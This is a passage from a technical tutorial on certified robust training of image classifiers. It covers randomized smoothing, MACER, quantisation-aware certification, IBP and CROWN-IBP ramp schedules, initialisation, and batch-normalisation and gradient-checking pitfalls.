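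Salman and colleagues used between one and eight samples in training, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, m. With eight samples and ten attack steps, each image would need 80 gradient computations for the attack alone. For testing they used up to 128 samples and found that more did not make the attack much stronger. On CIFAR-10, their best networks raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. A biased and noisy gradient was therefore enough for large gains, although these figures do not separate the effect of the number of samples from that of adversarial training as a whole.

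An unbiased estimator exists too. G is an integral of F against a Gaussian density centred at x, and differentiating the density instead of F gives

∇G(x) = average of (δ/σ²) · F(x + δ)

The unbiased estimate needs no derivative of the network, so it works even for the step function f. PGPE applies the same identity to the weights. But Salman and colleagues found that attacks based on the unbiased estimate were weak, and they suspect high variance. A simple calculation supports this. If F is always 0.5, the true gradient and the SmoothAdv estimate are both zero, but the unbiased estimate has a typical length of about 4.9 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and 128 samples. The gradient of a smoothed probability cannot be longer than 0.8 at this σ, so noise would dominate the estimate.

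After the attack, the program holds the attacked input constant and trains the weights on the average of the ordinary cross-entropy losses at its noisy copies. With more than one sample, this average differs from the loss that the attack maximised, so the envelope theorem does not justify leaving the attack out of the gradient.

These certificates give weak guarantees against perturbations that can change every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in each coordinate can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 24.0% for SmoothAdv at about this length and report that smoothing does no better than guessing at 16/255.

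### Differentiating the certified radius

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains directly on the certified radius, without the attack. The formula for R is smooth in p_A and p_B, so the only obstacle to a gradient is that these probabilities come from counting f's discrete outputs. MACER replaces the counts with the network's class probabilities, averaged over noise samples. The gradient can then flow from the radius through Φ⁻¹ and the averages to the weights.

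The loss adds a hinge term to the cross-entropy that penalises correctly classified images whose radius is below a chosen threshold. The threshold also limits the gradient, which matters because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit near 1. The slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, but 38 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. Without a threshold, the images that the network already classifies most safely could dominate the update. Sampling also introduces a bias, because Φ⁻¹ curves upwards above 0.5, so random errors in estimating a high p_A tend to inflate the radius during training. The final certificate avoids this by using a conservative lower estimate of p_A.

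On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, MACER reached an average certified radius of 0.556 after 61.6 hours of training. Zhai and colleagues report that it trains much faster than SmoothAdv because it needs no attack. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER can raise the average radius by 10–20% but requires more than ten times as much computation for training. Both reports can be right if the second compares MACER with plain training on noisy images, which needs only one noisy copy of each image per step.

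### Rounding, pruning and spikes

Quantisation stores weights or neuron outputs with fewer bits by rounding them to a grid. The usual substitute gradient, the straight-through estimator, rounds in the forward pass but sets the derivative of rounding to 1 in the backward pass. For example, with a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds to q = 0.3, and the loss (q − 0.5)² is 0.04. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is zero, but the substitute gives −0.4. A gradient descent step using the substitute, with learning rate 0.1, moves the weight to 0.38, which rounds to 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.01.

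Spiking networks have a similar problem, because each neuron outputs 1 if its internal value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A common substitute derivative is a bump around the threshold, such as max(0, 1 − |v|), where v is the internal value minus the threshold. IBP can pass both interval limits through this step function, as it does with a ReLU. But if v ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, the substitute is zero at both limits. The neuron is as unstable as possible, since its output could be 0 or 1, yet no gradient from the certified loss passes back through it to narrow the interval. A wider bump would pass a gradient but resemble the real step less closely.

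CACTUS, the method in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025), avoids differentiating through rounding. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the grid spacing, so CACTUS searches for the changes of up to η per weight that most increase the loss, and trains on the loss at the changed weights. If the search were exact and η large enough, this loss would be at least as high as the loss of the rounded network. The allowed changes do not depend on the weights, so the envelope theorem would also justify holding the worst change constant when computing the gradient. In practice, the search is approximate, and the certified part of the loss comes from SABR, which can underestimate the worst case.

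Xu and Singh certified the finished CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with a complete verifier:

| Training method | Unrounded | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 35.13% | 12.11% | 1.12% |
| QA-IBP | 22.53% | – | 20.75% |
| CACTUS | 32.65% | 31.89% | 28.81% |

QA-IBP is an earlier method that combines IBP with 8-bit quantisation. Xu and Singh retrained it, and their version may be a weak baseline, because its 22.53% before rounding is far below the 34.97% published for plain IBP. SABR's fall at 16 bits is surprising, because rounding an ordinary weight to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.05%. Some of the loss may come from how the networks were converted or verified.

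The benefit of CACTUS may come from a general insensitivity to weight changes more than from an accurate model of rounding. Xu and Singh use η = 0.25. If the weights lay between −1 and 1, 8-bit rounding would move them by at most 0.004, about a sixtieth of that. Yet lowering η to 0.1 reduced the 8-bit result to 16.72%, while raising the unrounded one to 36.27%. Comparing CACTUS with the straight-through estimator under the same certified loss would help to separate these two explanations.

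Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, needs no substitute gradient for the weights that remain. CACTUS trains the full network and a pruned copy together, and chooses which weights to prune again for each batch. A pruned weight receives no gradient from the copy but still receives one from the full network, so it can grow and return. The gradient leaves out the effect of a weight change on which weights are kept, because that choice is a step function. When Xu and Singh removed 70% of the weights individually within each layer, CACTUS kept a certified accuracy of 32.46%, compared with 31.73% for SABR. When they removed whole structures such as filters, the difference was much larger, with 30.41% for CACTUS and 22.38% for SABR.

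## Choosing the perturbation schedule

At ε = 0 every bound is exact, and detaching the intermediate bounds of a linear relaxation does not change the gradient. As ε rises, bounds loosen and neurons become unstable. The perturbation schedule therefore controls how much of the gradient an approximation can leave out, and for how many updates. Schedules also affect certified accuracy directly, and published schedules for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 range from 70 to 3,200 epochs.

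### From exact bounds to loose ones

As ε rises from 0 to 0.5 in the toy network from the first section, the smallest true margin is 1.5 − 2ε and the IBP bound is 1.5 − 4ε. Both equal the ordinary margin, 1.5, at ε = 0. The IBP bound is too low by 2ε for every ε above 0, even though the first neuron stays stable until ε = 1/6. A linear relaxation is exact while every neuron is stable, because the network is then linear over the whole box.

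Detaching also matters only once a neuron becomes unstable. Take a neuron z = wx + b with w = 1 and an input centred at 1. The upper bound on its ReLU output is u = w(1 + ε) + b whenever u is positive. The table gives the derivative of this bound with respect to w for two values of b, one that makes the neuron active at ε = 0 and one that makes it inactive.

| b | ε | Interval of z | Slope of upper line | Full derivative | l and u detached |
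|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.75] | 1 (stable) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | [−0.25, 1.25] | 0.833 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| −0.5 | 1 | [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | [−0.75, −0.25] | 0 (stable) | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.75 | [−1.25, 0.25] | 0.167 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| −1.5 | 1 | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

These numbers are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training run. In every row, the detached derivative equals the full derivative times the slope. As ε grows further, both slopes approach 1/2, so the detached derivative would approach half the full derivative for either neuron.

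The effect of detaching differs most between the two neurons just after ε passes 0.5, when both become unstable. Detaching barely changes the derivative for the neuron with b = −0.5. For the neuron with b = −1.5, the full derivative jumps from 0 to 1.5, while the detached one rises gradually from 0. Detaching therefore removes a sudden change in the gradient, but it also leaves almost no gradient to make a newly unstable neuron stable again.

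### How β and κ limit the linear bound

In the usual CROWN-IBP schedule, the weight β of the linear bound falls linearly from 1 to 0 as ε rises to its target, so the linear bound has the most weight when ε is small and few neurons are unstable. Suppose the target in the example above is ε = 1. At ε = 0.75, β is 0.25, so the IBP part has weight 0.75, and it keeps its full derivative. If the intermediate bounds are detached only in the linear part, the combined derivative is 1.68 for the neuron with b = −0.5 and 1.39 for the one with b = −1.5, compared with 1.75 for both when nothing is detached.

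An approximation in the linear bound stops affecting the gradient once β reaches 0. It can still affect the final network because it has already changed the weights that the remaining epochs start from.

If β stays at 1, as in the runs by Zhang and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the approximation affects training until it ends, at the full radius and with no IBP term to compensate. In the example, every later update would use derivatives of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 2. Holding β at 1 also maximises the time during which loss fusion can harm training. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 56.39% at ε = 2/255 without loss fusion and 39.56% with it. Loss fusion changes the bound as well as its gradient, so this gap of almost 17 points does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

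The clean loss has weight κ and the certified loss has weight 1 − κ, so κ further reduces the influence of the linear bound. If κ and β both fall linearly from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, the weight on the linear bound is t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the ramp-up completed and the slope of the cross-entropy is ignored. This weight is zero at both ends and peaks at 1/4 halfway through. If κ is 0 throughout and β still falls from 1 to 0, the weight is 1 − t, which is highest at the start.

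Zhang and colleagues compared three κ schedules on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using their largest architecture:

| κ during the ramp-up | IBP, ordinary | IBP, certified | CROWN-IBP, ordinary | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 40.59% | 28.78% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| 1 to 0 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% | 27.32% | 54.53% | 30.45% |

The final value of κ sets the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, while the starting value matters much less. Zhang and colleagues recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe first choice. Keeping κ at 0 throughout gave the best certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP here, but doing so removes the clean loss that stabilises IBP early on.

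### Ramp length across many architectures

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 small and medium architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. They combined the three κ schedules with ramps of 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs on MNIST and 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. With short ramps and κ = 0, IBP failed to converge reliably on every architecture. CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy at every ramp length.

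The benefit of CROWN-IBP is often clearest in the worst runs. On ten small MNIST architectures at ε = 0.4 with κ = 0, the median certified accuracy was 81.11% for IBP and 81.43% for CROWN-IBP, but the lowest was 62.58% for IBP and 75.44% for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one medium architecture trained with IBP, with κ falling to 0.5, reached an ordinary accuracy of 45.88% but a certified accuracy of 2.07%, a failure that could not be detected from ordinary accuracy alone. With CROWN-IBP and the same κ schedule, the worst medium architecture reached a certified accuracy of 23.34%.

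Shorter ramps improved certified accuracy on the medium MNIST architectures at small radii. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. One network trained at ε = 0.1 had certificates for 99.99% of its training images but only 94.37% of its test images. Adding an L1 penalty on the weights lowered the training figure to 99.02% and raised the test figure to 96.40%.

For their best CIFAR-10 results, Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs, with 320 at ε = 0, 1,600 ramping up ε, and the rest at the full radius. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 2,600 and 3,040. This schedule used a smaller batch size and later learning-rate drops than that of Gowal and colleagues, and it improved both IBP and CROWN-IBP by about one percentage point.

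A change of schedule on MNIST had opposite effects on CROWN-IBP and IBP. Zhang and colleagues switched from a ramp of 10,000 updates, about 17 epochs at a batch size of 100, to one of 50 epochs at a batch size of 256. At ε = 0.4, the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP rose from 87.16% to 87.94%, while IBP became about one to two points worse. The new ramp was three times as long in epochs but had only about 11,700 updates. The learning rate and total training length also changed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of ramp length itself.

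### Why intervals explode at the start

Shi and colleagues asked why IBP needs such long ramps, and found one cause in the initial weights. Let D_i be the average width of the intervals just before the ReLUs of layer i, n_i the number of inputs to each neuron in that layer, and E|W_i| the average absolute value of its weights. Before training,

D_i = (n_i/2) · E|W_i| · D_(i−1)

An affine layer sums n_i interval widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight, which gives the factor n_i · E|W_i|. The factor 1/2 comes from the previous layer's ReLU, which removes the part of each interval that lies below zero. Because the initial weights are symmetric around zero, this part is on average half of the total width.

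If the factor (n_i/2) · E|W_i| is well above 1, the intervals widen from layer to layer. Common initialisations keep ordinary signals at a steady size by giving weights a typical magnitude proportional to 1/√n_i. This works for ordinary signals because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths never cancel, so the factor grows with √n_i. Shi and colleagues measured it for layers of several sizes:

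| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(For uniform Kaiming weights the paper prints the formula √3/4 · √n, but the measured values match √6/4 · √n.)

The seven-layer network that recent papers use has hidden layers with 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs per neuron. The product of these layers' Xavier factors exceeds 100,000. A small ε offsets this growth because the interval widths shrink with ε, and training can then reduce the factors before ε becomes large. Shi and colleagues therefore describe a long ramp-up as a time-consuming way to find a better initialisation.

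Their IBP initialisation sets the factor to 1 directly. It draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, for which E|W| = √(2/π) · σ. Solving for σ gives

σ = √(2π)/n

For a layer with n = 576 inputs, σ is about 0.0044, compared with 0.024 for Xavier weights. Such small weights also weaken the ordinary signal. According to the variance formula that Shi and colleagues use, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by π/n, so this layer shrinks the signal's typical size by a factor of about 14. They suggest that this may harm the early ramp-up, when ε is small and training is close to ordinary training.

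The advantage of IBP initialisation in interval width also fades quickly. With batch normalisation in every layer, the last layer's intervals after the first epoch were about 110 times as wide without IBP initialisation as with it, assuming the reported logarithms are natural. A few epochs later, they were less than twice as wide.

### Inactive neurons and batch normalisation

As described earlier, IBP training tends to switch neurons off, which is another reason to use a long ramp. An inactive neuron's output interval has zero width, which tightens the final bound, but the neuron contributes nothing to the output. If it is inactive for every training image, its own weights receive no gradient from the classification loss that could reactivate it. Shi and colleagues observed more inactive neurons after shorter ramps.

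Batch normalisation counteracts this by moving each neuron's values towards an average of zero, which makes its intervals less likely to lie entirely below zero. The learned shift that follows can undo part of this effect. Earlier certified networks lacked batch normalisation in some or all layers. The seven-layer network, for example, had it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer.

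Shi and colleagues tested the two steps of batch normalisation separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 160 epochs of training:

| Batch normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 30.09% |
| Centring only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 31.93% |
| Scaling only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 34.42% |

Scaling increased the share of active neurons even more than centring, which has an obvious effect on activity. Shi and colleagues conjecture that scaling makes optimisation easier in general, so training is less likely to lower the loss by switching neurons off. Batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, so the gain in certified accuracy may not come entirely from the extra active neurons.

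CROWN-IBP needs less help of this kind because its linear bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons. About 19% of its neurons were active even without the penalties described next.

### Two penalties during the ramp-up

Shi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss while ε rises. The tightness penalty keeps the intervals in each hidden layer from becoming much wider than the input intervals. With m hidden layers and a tolerance T of 0.5, it is

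(1/(Tm)) · Σ max(0, T − D₀/D_i)

where D₀ is now the average width of the input intervals, and the program measures every average on the current batch. A layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input intervals.

This penalty is almost flat when the intervals are very wide. A 1% change in D_i changes the layer's term, before the division by Tm, by about 0.01 · D₀/D_i. The change is 0.001 when the layer's intervals are ten times as wide as the input's, but only 0.0000001 when they are 100,000 times as wide. IBP initialisation starts training where the penalty still has a useful slope, which may be why Shi and colleagues found that it helps the penalty work.

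The balance penalty discourages layers in which inactive neurons dominate. The natural measure would be the number of active neurons divided by the number of inactive ones. But a count is a step function and gives no useful gradient. Shi and colleagues instead use the centre c_j of each neuron's interval and compute

a_i = (sum of c_j over active neurons) / (−sum of c_j over inactive neurons)

They compute a second ratio, v_i, in which the squared distance of each centre from the layer's average centre replaces c_j. The penalty is

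(1/(Tm)) · Σ [max(0, T − min(a_i, 1/a_i)) + max(0, T − min(v_i, 1/v_i))]

so it is zero once both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2. It applies only when the layer has at least one active and one inactive neuron.

Sorting neurons into active and inactive still has no useful derivative, but the centres do, so the gradient can move neurons towards a different state. Suppose a layer has two active neurons with centres at 1 and eight inactive ones with centres at −1. The ratio a is 2/8 = 0.25, which is too low. Raising one inactive neuron's centre by 0.1 increases the ratio to 0.253 and brings that neuron closer to zero. Raising one active neuron's centre by 0.1 increases the ratio to 0.263.

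The gradient therefore tends to make active neurons more active, which leaves the counts unchanged. If both active centres doubled to 2, a would reach 0.5, but the layer would still have eight inactive neurons. The second ratio does not prevent this. In this example it is 4 before and after the doubling, so its part of the penalty stays positive but has zero gradient.

Like the linear bound in CROWN-IBP, the penalties disappear by the end of the ramp-up. Their weight is λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), with λ₀ = 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact value of λ₀ matters little on CIFAR-10, where values from 0.1 to 2 gave average certified accuracies between 33.09% and 34.58%.

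### What each change contributed

Shi and colleagues trained the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with two schedules. Both began with one epoch at ε = 0. The shorter schedule then increased ε over 20 epochs and held it at the full radius for 49, while the longer one increased it over 80 and held it for 79. The table gives certified accuracies from IBP, averaged over five runs.

| Batch normalisation | IBP initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
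|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | none | 29.82% | 30.57% |
| Convolutions only | no | none | 28.88% | 30.79% |
| Every hidden layer | no | none | 30.12% | 32.99% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | none | 30.40% | 32.37% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | tightness | 31.04% | 33.26% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | balance | 30.62% | 33.54% |
| Every hidden layer | no | both | 30.71% | 33.66% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | both | 31.19% | 34.42% |

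The standard deviations lie between 0.10 and 0.49 points, so differences of a few tenths are uncertain. With 160 epochs, adding batch normalisation to the fully connected layer gained 2.2 points, while using it only after the convolutions made hardly any difference. IBP initialisation did not help on its own, but it gained about 0.8 points with both penalties. Replacing Xavier initialisation with Kaiming, which has larger growth factors, lowered plain IBP from 32.99% to 31.93%.

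Schedule length still mattered with these changes. The longer schedule improved the complete method by 3.2 points and IBP with batch normalisation alone by 2.9. The complete method trained for 70 epochs was worse than IBP with batch normalisation alone trained for 160. The longer schedule also had more epochs at the full radius, so the gain does not come from the ramp-up alone.

On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, Shi and colleagues lengthened the ramp from 10 epochs to 20 while keeping total training at 80 epochs. The complete method's result changed from 17.55% to 17.64% on the seven-layer network and from 17.51% to 17.25% on a wide residual network. Ramp length made no consistent difference at this small radius.

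CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did worse than IBP on these short CIFAR-10 schedules, reaching 28.71% with 70 epochs and 30.33% with 160. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP handles short ramps better, but they used the original method, without loss fusion. When Shi and colleagues trained the original version for 160 epochs with full batch normalisation, it reached 33.07%, about the same as IBP with the same normalisation. Adding IBP initialisation or the penalties to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference.

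### Epochs, updates and cost

On CIFAR-10, the best 160-epoch run by Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, the figure quoted earlier for plain IBP, compared with 33.06% for the 3,200-epoch CROWN-IBP run by Zhang and colleagues. The published schedules differ much less in the number of updates than in epochs, because Zhang and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 for their long run and the other runs used 128. The update counts here are calculated from the batch sizes and the 50,000 training images.

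| Training run | Ramp | Total | Updates during ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, long run | 1,600 epochs | 3,200 epochs | 78,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, shorter schedule | 20 epochs | 70 epochs | 7,800 |
| Shi and colleagues, longer schedule | 80 epochs | 160 epochs | 31,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, ε = 2/255 | 80 epochs | 160 epochs | 31,000 |
| Mao and colleagues, ε = 8/255 | 120 epochs | 240 epochs | 47,000 |

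Shi and colleagues thus cut the ramp-up by a factor of 20 in epochs but only 2.5 in updates. Training time depends mainly on the number of epochs, so the shorter ramp-up still saves time. Their complete method took about 2.6 hours on a single graphics processor for 160 epochs, while a 2,000-epoch version of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion took about 22 times as much processor time. During the ramp-up, an epoch took 54.8 seconds with IBP, 64.0 with the penalties and 78.5 with CROWN-IBP. Afterwards, all three took 54.8 seconds per epoch.

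Mao and colleagues used batch normalisation in every layer, IBP initialisation and the penalties for all the certified training methods in their library. At ε = 8/255, their IBP network reached 35.28% with 240 epochs, 0.31 points above the best 160-epoch run. At ε = 2/255, they trained for 160 epochs, as Shi and colleagues did, but raised IBP from 52.85% to 55.99%. In both cases they also tuned more settings and used a stronger verifier, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the schedule. However, the larger gain came without a longer schedule, which suggests that once training lasts 160 epochs, the other settings matter more than adding epochs.

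### Setting up a run

The evidence supports the following order of choices for an ordinary ReLU network:

1. **Network.** Put batch normalisation after every hidden layer, and use IBP initialisation and both penalties when training with IBP. A ramp tuned without them may be longer than necessary.
2. **Ramp length.** Start with 20 epochs on MNIST at a batch size of 256. On CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128, start with 80 epochs for ε = 2/255 and 120 for ε = 8/255. If the batch size changes, keep the number of updates roughly the same. Shi and colleagues raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that, which keeps it small while the intervals are widest.
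3. **Target ε.** Train at the radius used for testing unless the network overfits. Mao and colleagues train at twice the test radius for MNIST at ε = 0.1, and try factors of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At larger radii they use the test radius, and Shi and colleagues found little benefit from a factor of 1.1 on CIFAR-10.
4. **β and κ.** Plain IBP is a reasonable default at large radii. If IBP is unstable and the number of classes is small, use CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and lower β from 1 to 0. At small radii, also try holding β at 1. Lower κ from 1 to 0, and choose a higher final value if ordinary accuracy matters more.
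5. **Learning rate.** Keep it constant until ε reaches its target. Mao and colleagues then multiply it by 0.2 twice, at epochs 120 and 140 of 160, or 200 and 220 of 240. An earlier drop would slow the weights down while the loss is still changing.

One can check the ramp length by doubling it and leaving the number of epochs at the full radius unchanged. The longer ramp is worth keeping only if it raises certified accuracy on held-out images by more than the usual difference between random seeds, which was about 0.3 points in the CIFAR-10 runs by Shi and colleagues.

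Certified accuracy can fall during the ramp-up simply because the task becomes harder as ε rises. The ramp is probably too short if certified accuracy doesn't recover after ε stops rising, or if training fails for some seeds or architectures but succeeds for others. With ten classes, training can also get stuck at a certified loss of about 2.30 (log 10), which is the loss of a network that gives every class the same score for every input. Other signs are a growing share of inactive neurons and hidden intervals that stay much wider than the input intervals. A large gap between certified accuracy on training and test images suggests overfitting instead, which a longer ramp may make worse.

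Zhang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues report no experiment that varies ramp length and detaching together, and the one-neuron calculation does not determine how the two would interact. When β falls to 0, a shorter ramp means fewer updates with an incomplete gradient. But it also gives the network less time to narrow its intervals, so more neurons may be unstable during those updates. When β stays at 1, detaching affects the gradient until training ends, whatever the ramp length, so any effect of detaching should be easiest to detect in that setting.

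## Checking an implementation and measuring the effect of a gradient choice

Before comparing full and detached gradients, a researcher needs to confirm that the program computes each as intended. Checks on single derivatives take little time and can rule out many faults before any full training run.

### Finite-difference tests

A finite-difference test compares the library's gradient with the change in the loss when the weights move slightly. For a direction v in weight space and a small step h, these two numbers should agree:

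∇L · v  and  (L(θ + hv) − L(θ − hv)) / (2h)

A random v tests all the weights at once. If the numbers disagree, repeating the test with directions that change only one layer shows where the error is.

In the toy network from the first section, the linear bound is q = 2.5 − aw − a with a = w/(w + 1). At w = 2 and h = 0.001, recomputing a at w + h and w − h gives q = 0.499 and q = 0.501, so the finite-difference estimate is −1, which matches the full gradient. Holding a fixed at 2/3 for both points gives −2/3, which matches the detached gradient. Comparing the program's gradient with these two estimates shows which one it computes. If neither matches, holding other quantities fixed one at a time can identify the missing gradient path.

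The test needs double precision. For a loss near 1, rounding just the final value to single precision can change the estimate by 0.00006 at h = 0.001 and by 0.06 at h = 0.000001. The researcher should also fix the batch, the data augmentation and the attack's random start.

To handle switching points, the program can record every neuron's state, lower slope and weight signs at both test points, and skip directions in which any of them change. Shrinking h also helps to distinguish a kink, where the estimate settles at the average of the two slopes, from a jump, where it grows in magnitude without limit. In the earlier example where CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 at w = 0, the estimate is −499.5 at h = 0.001 and −4,999.5 at h = 0.0001.

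Three tests of the bounds themselves are also useful:

- At ε = 0, the certified loss must equal the ordinary loss, and detaching the intermediate bounds must not change the gradient.
- At any ε, no attacked or randomly chosen input may have a margin below the bound.
- With the lower slope of every unstable neuron set to 0, the linear bound must be at least as tight as the IBP bound.

The third test follows from a result in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021). IBP is equivalent to a linear relaxation in which every bounding line is constant, so lines that are at least as tight over the whole interval cannot give a looser final bound. CROWN's usual rule for choosing the lower slope does not guarantee such lines, so a CROWN bound looser than IBP's does not indicate a bug when that rule is used.

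### Two batch normalisation faults

A finite-difference test can pass even when the program differentiates the wrong loss. Mao and colleagues found two faults of this kind in published implementations of batch normalisation.

One fault occurs with gradient accumulation, which splits a batch too large for memory into sub-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. The faulty programs normalised each sub-batch with its own mean and variance. Suppose a neuron has the clean values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four images, and each interval has a radius of 0.5. The full batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so the interval for the second image becomes [−0.67, −0.22] and the neuron is inactive. A sub-batch of the first two images has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same interval becomes [0.5, 1.5]. The neuron is then active, and its interval is more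 than twice as wide.

The computed gradient is correct for the average of the sub-batch losses, but this average is not the full-batch loss. Mao and colleagues fix this by computing the statistics on the full batch and using them for every sub-batch. This takes an extra forward pass, which needs little computation compared with a full update. One can test the fix by comparing the accumulated gradient with the gradient of the undivided batch. Both versions should detach the statistics for this test, since processing one sub-batch at a time normally treats the precomputed statistics as constants.

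The other fault, described in the first section, mixed two sets of statistics within a single training step. Write s_batch for the current batch's statistics, s_run for the long-run averages, and w_rob for the weight of the robust loss. The training loss was then

(1 − w_rob) · L_clean(θ, s_batch) + w_rob · L_robust(θ, s_run)

If the long-run mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2, the clean value 3 in the example becomes 0.5 in the robust loss but −0.45 in the clean loss, so the neuron is active in the first and inactive in the second. Using s_batch for the attack and both losses fixes this. The test at ε = 0 detects the fault because the two losses should be equal there.

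According to Mao and colleagues, the second fault had prevented training with w_rob strictly between 0 and 1. After the repair, they tuned w_rob to 0.7 for SABR and 0.9 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, they tuned it to 1 for every method, which removes the clean loss.

The repairs leave open whether to detach the statistics. If a neuron's incoming weights shrink by 10%, its mean, standard deviation and interval radius before normalisation also shrink by 10%, so the normalised interval stays the same. With detached statistics, the gradient treats the standard deviation as fixed and falsely indicates that smaller weights would narrow the interval. To test whether a program keeps the gradient path through the statistics, one can multiply each of the neuron's incoming weights by the derivative of the certified loss with respect to that weight and add up the products. If the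 program keeps the path, the sum is zero apart from rounding and the effect of the small constant that libraries add to the variance, whereas detaching the statistics generally makes it nonzero.

The practical effect of such choices is unclear. Kaulen and colleagues note that some programs take the statistics for IBP from clean inputs and others from attacked inputs, and that nobody has established whether any version is decisively better.

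### Angle and size ratio

Once both gradients pass their tests, the next step is to measure how much they differ during training. Let g be the full gradient, ĝ the detached one, φ the angle between them, and r = ‖ĝ‖/‖g‖ their size ratio. With the same very small learning rate, a step using ĝ lowers the loss r · cos φ times as much as a step using g. If φ exceeds 90 degrees, the step using ĝ raises the loss.

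*GradRepair-ODE* (2026), a paper on training networks defined by differential equations, covers the case where g is unknown but its distance from ĝ is at most E. A sufficiently short step along −ĝ is then guaranteed to lower the loss if ‖ĝ‖ > E. If the loss is also smooth, with a gradient that changes by at most M per unit of distance, any learning rate η below this limit works:

η < 2(‖ĝ‖ − E) / (M‖ĝ‖)

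This condition is stricter than necessary when both gradients are available. In the earlier two-neuron example, the angle is 23 degrees and the size ratio is 0.38. The error has length 1.70 and ĝ has length 0.97, so the condition fails. The detached step still lowers the loss, by about 35% as much as the full step. The limit on η also assumes smoothness, which rules out jumps, so it does not apply when a step crosses a switch in CROWN's lower slope.

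Both quantities should be recorded throughout the ramp-up. The previous section followed two neurons, with biases of −0.5 and −1.5, as ε rose. If the loss is the sum of their upper bounds, the gradients with respect to their two weights are:

| ε | Full gradient | l and u detached | Angle | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1.25, 0) | (1.25, 0) | 0° | 1.00 |
| just above 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) | 45° | 0.71 |
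| 0.75 | (1.75, 1.75) | (1.46, 0.29) | 34° | 0.60 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | 27° | 0.56 |

The angle is largest just after the neurons become unstable, while the size ratio keeps falling. A measurement at the end of training would miss the largest change in direction.

In a real run, the program can compute both gradients every few hundred updates, at the same weights and on the same images, and use only one for training. Averaging each gradient over several batches before comparing them reduces sampling noise. This noise tends to cancel over many updates, but the effect of detaching may not. It also helps to compare the gradients layer by layer, and separately for the certified and clean losses. If the run uses Adam, a second comparison should divide both gradients by Adam's current divisors, since this is closer to the updates the weights receive.

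### Unstable neurons, time and memory

The share of unstable neurons helps explain changes in the angle. Mao and colleagues estimated it in two ways for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The lower estimate counts neurons that were active for some of 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image and inactive for others. The upper estimate counts neurons whose IBP interval contains zero.

| Training method | Upper estimate | Lower estimate |
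|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 3.42% | 1.53% |
| SABR | 2.82% | 1.37% |
| STAPS | 2.64% | 1.32% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.69% | 1.16% |
| TAPS | 1.68% | 1.00% |
| IBP | 1.26% | 0.97% |

Only the CROWN-IBP row is directly relevant to detaching, because the other methods do not use a linear relaxation in their training loss. The upper estimate applies because CROWN-IBP relaxes every neuron whose IBP interval contains zero, whether or not the neuron can actually switch.

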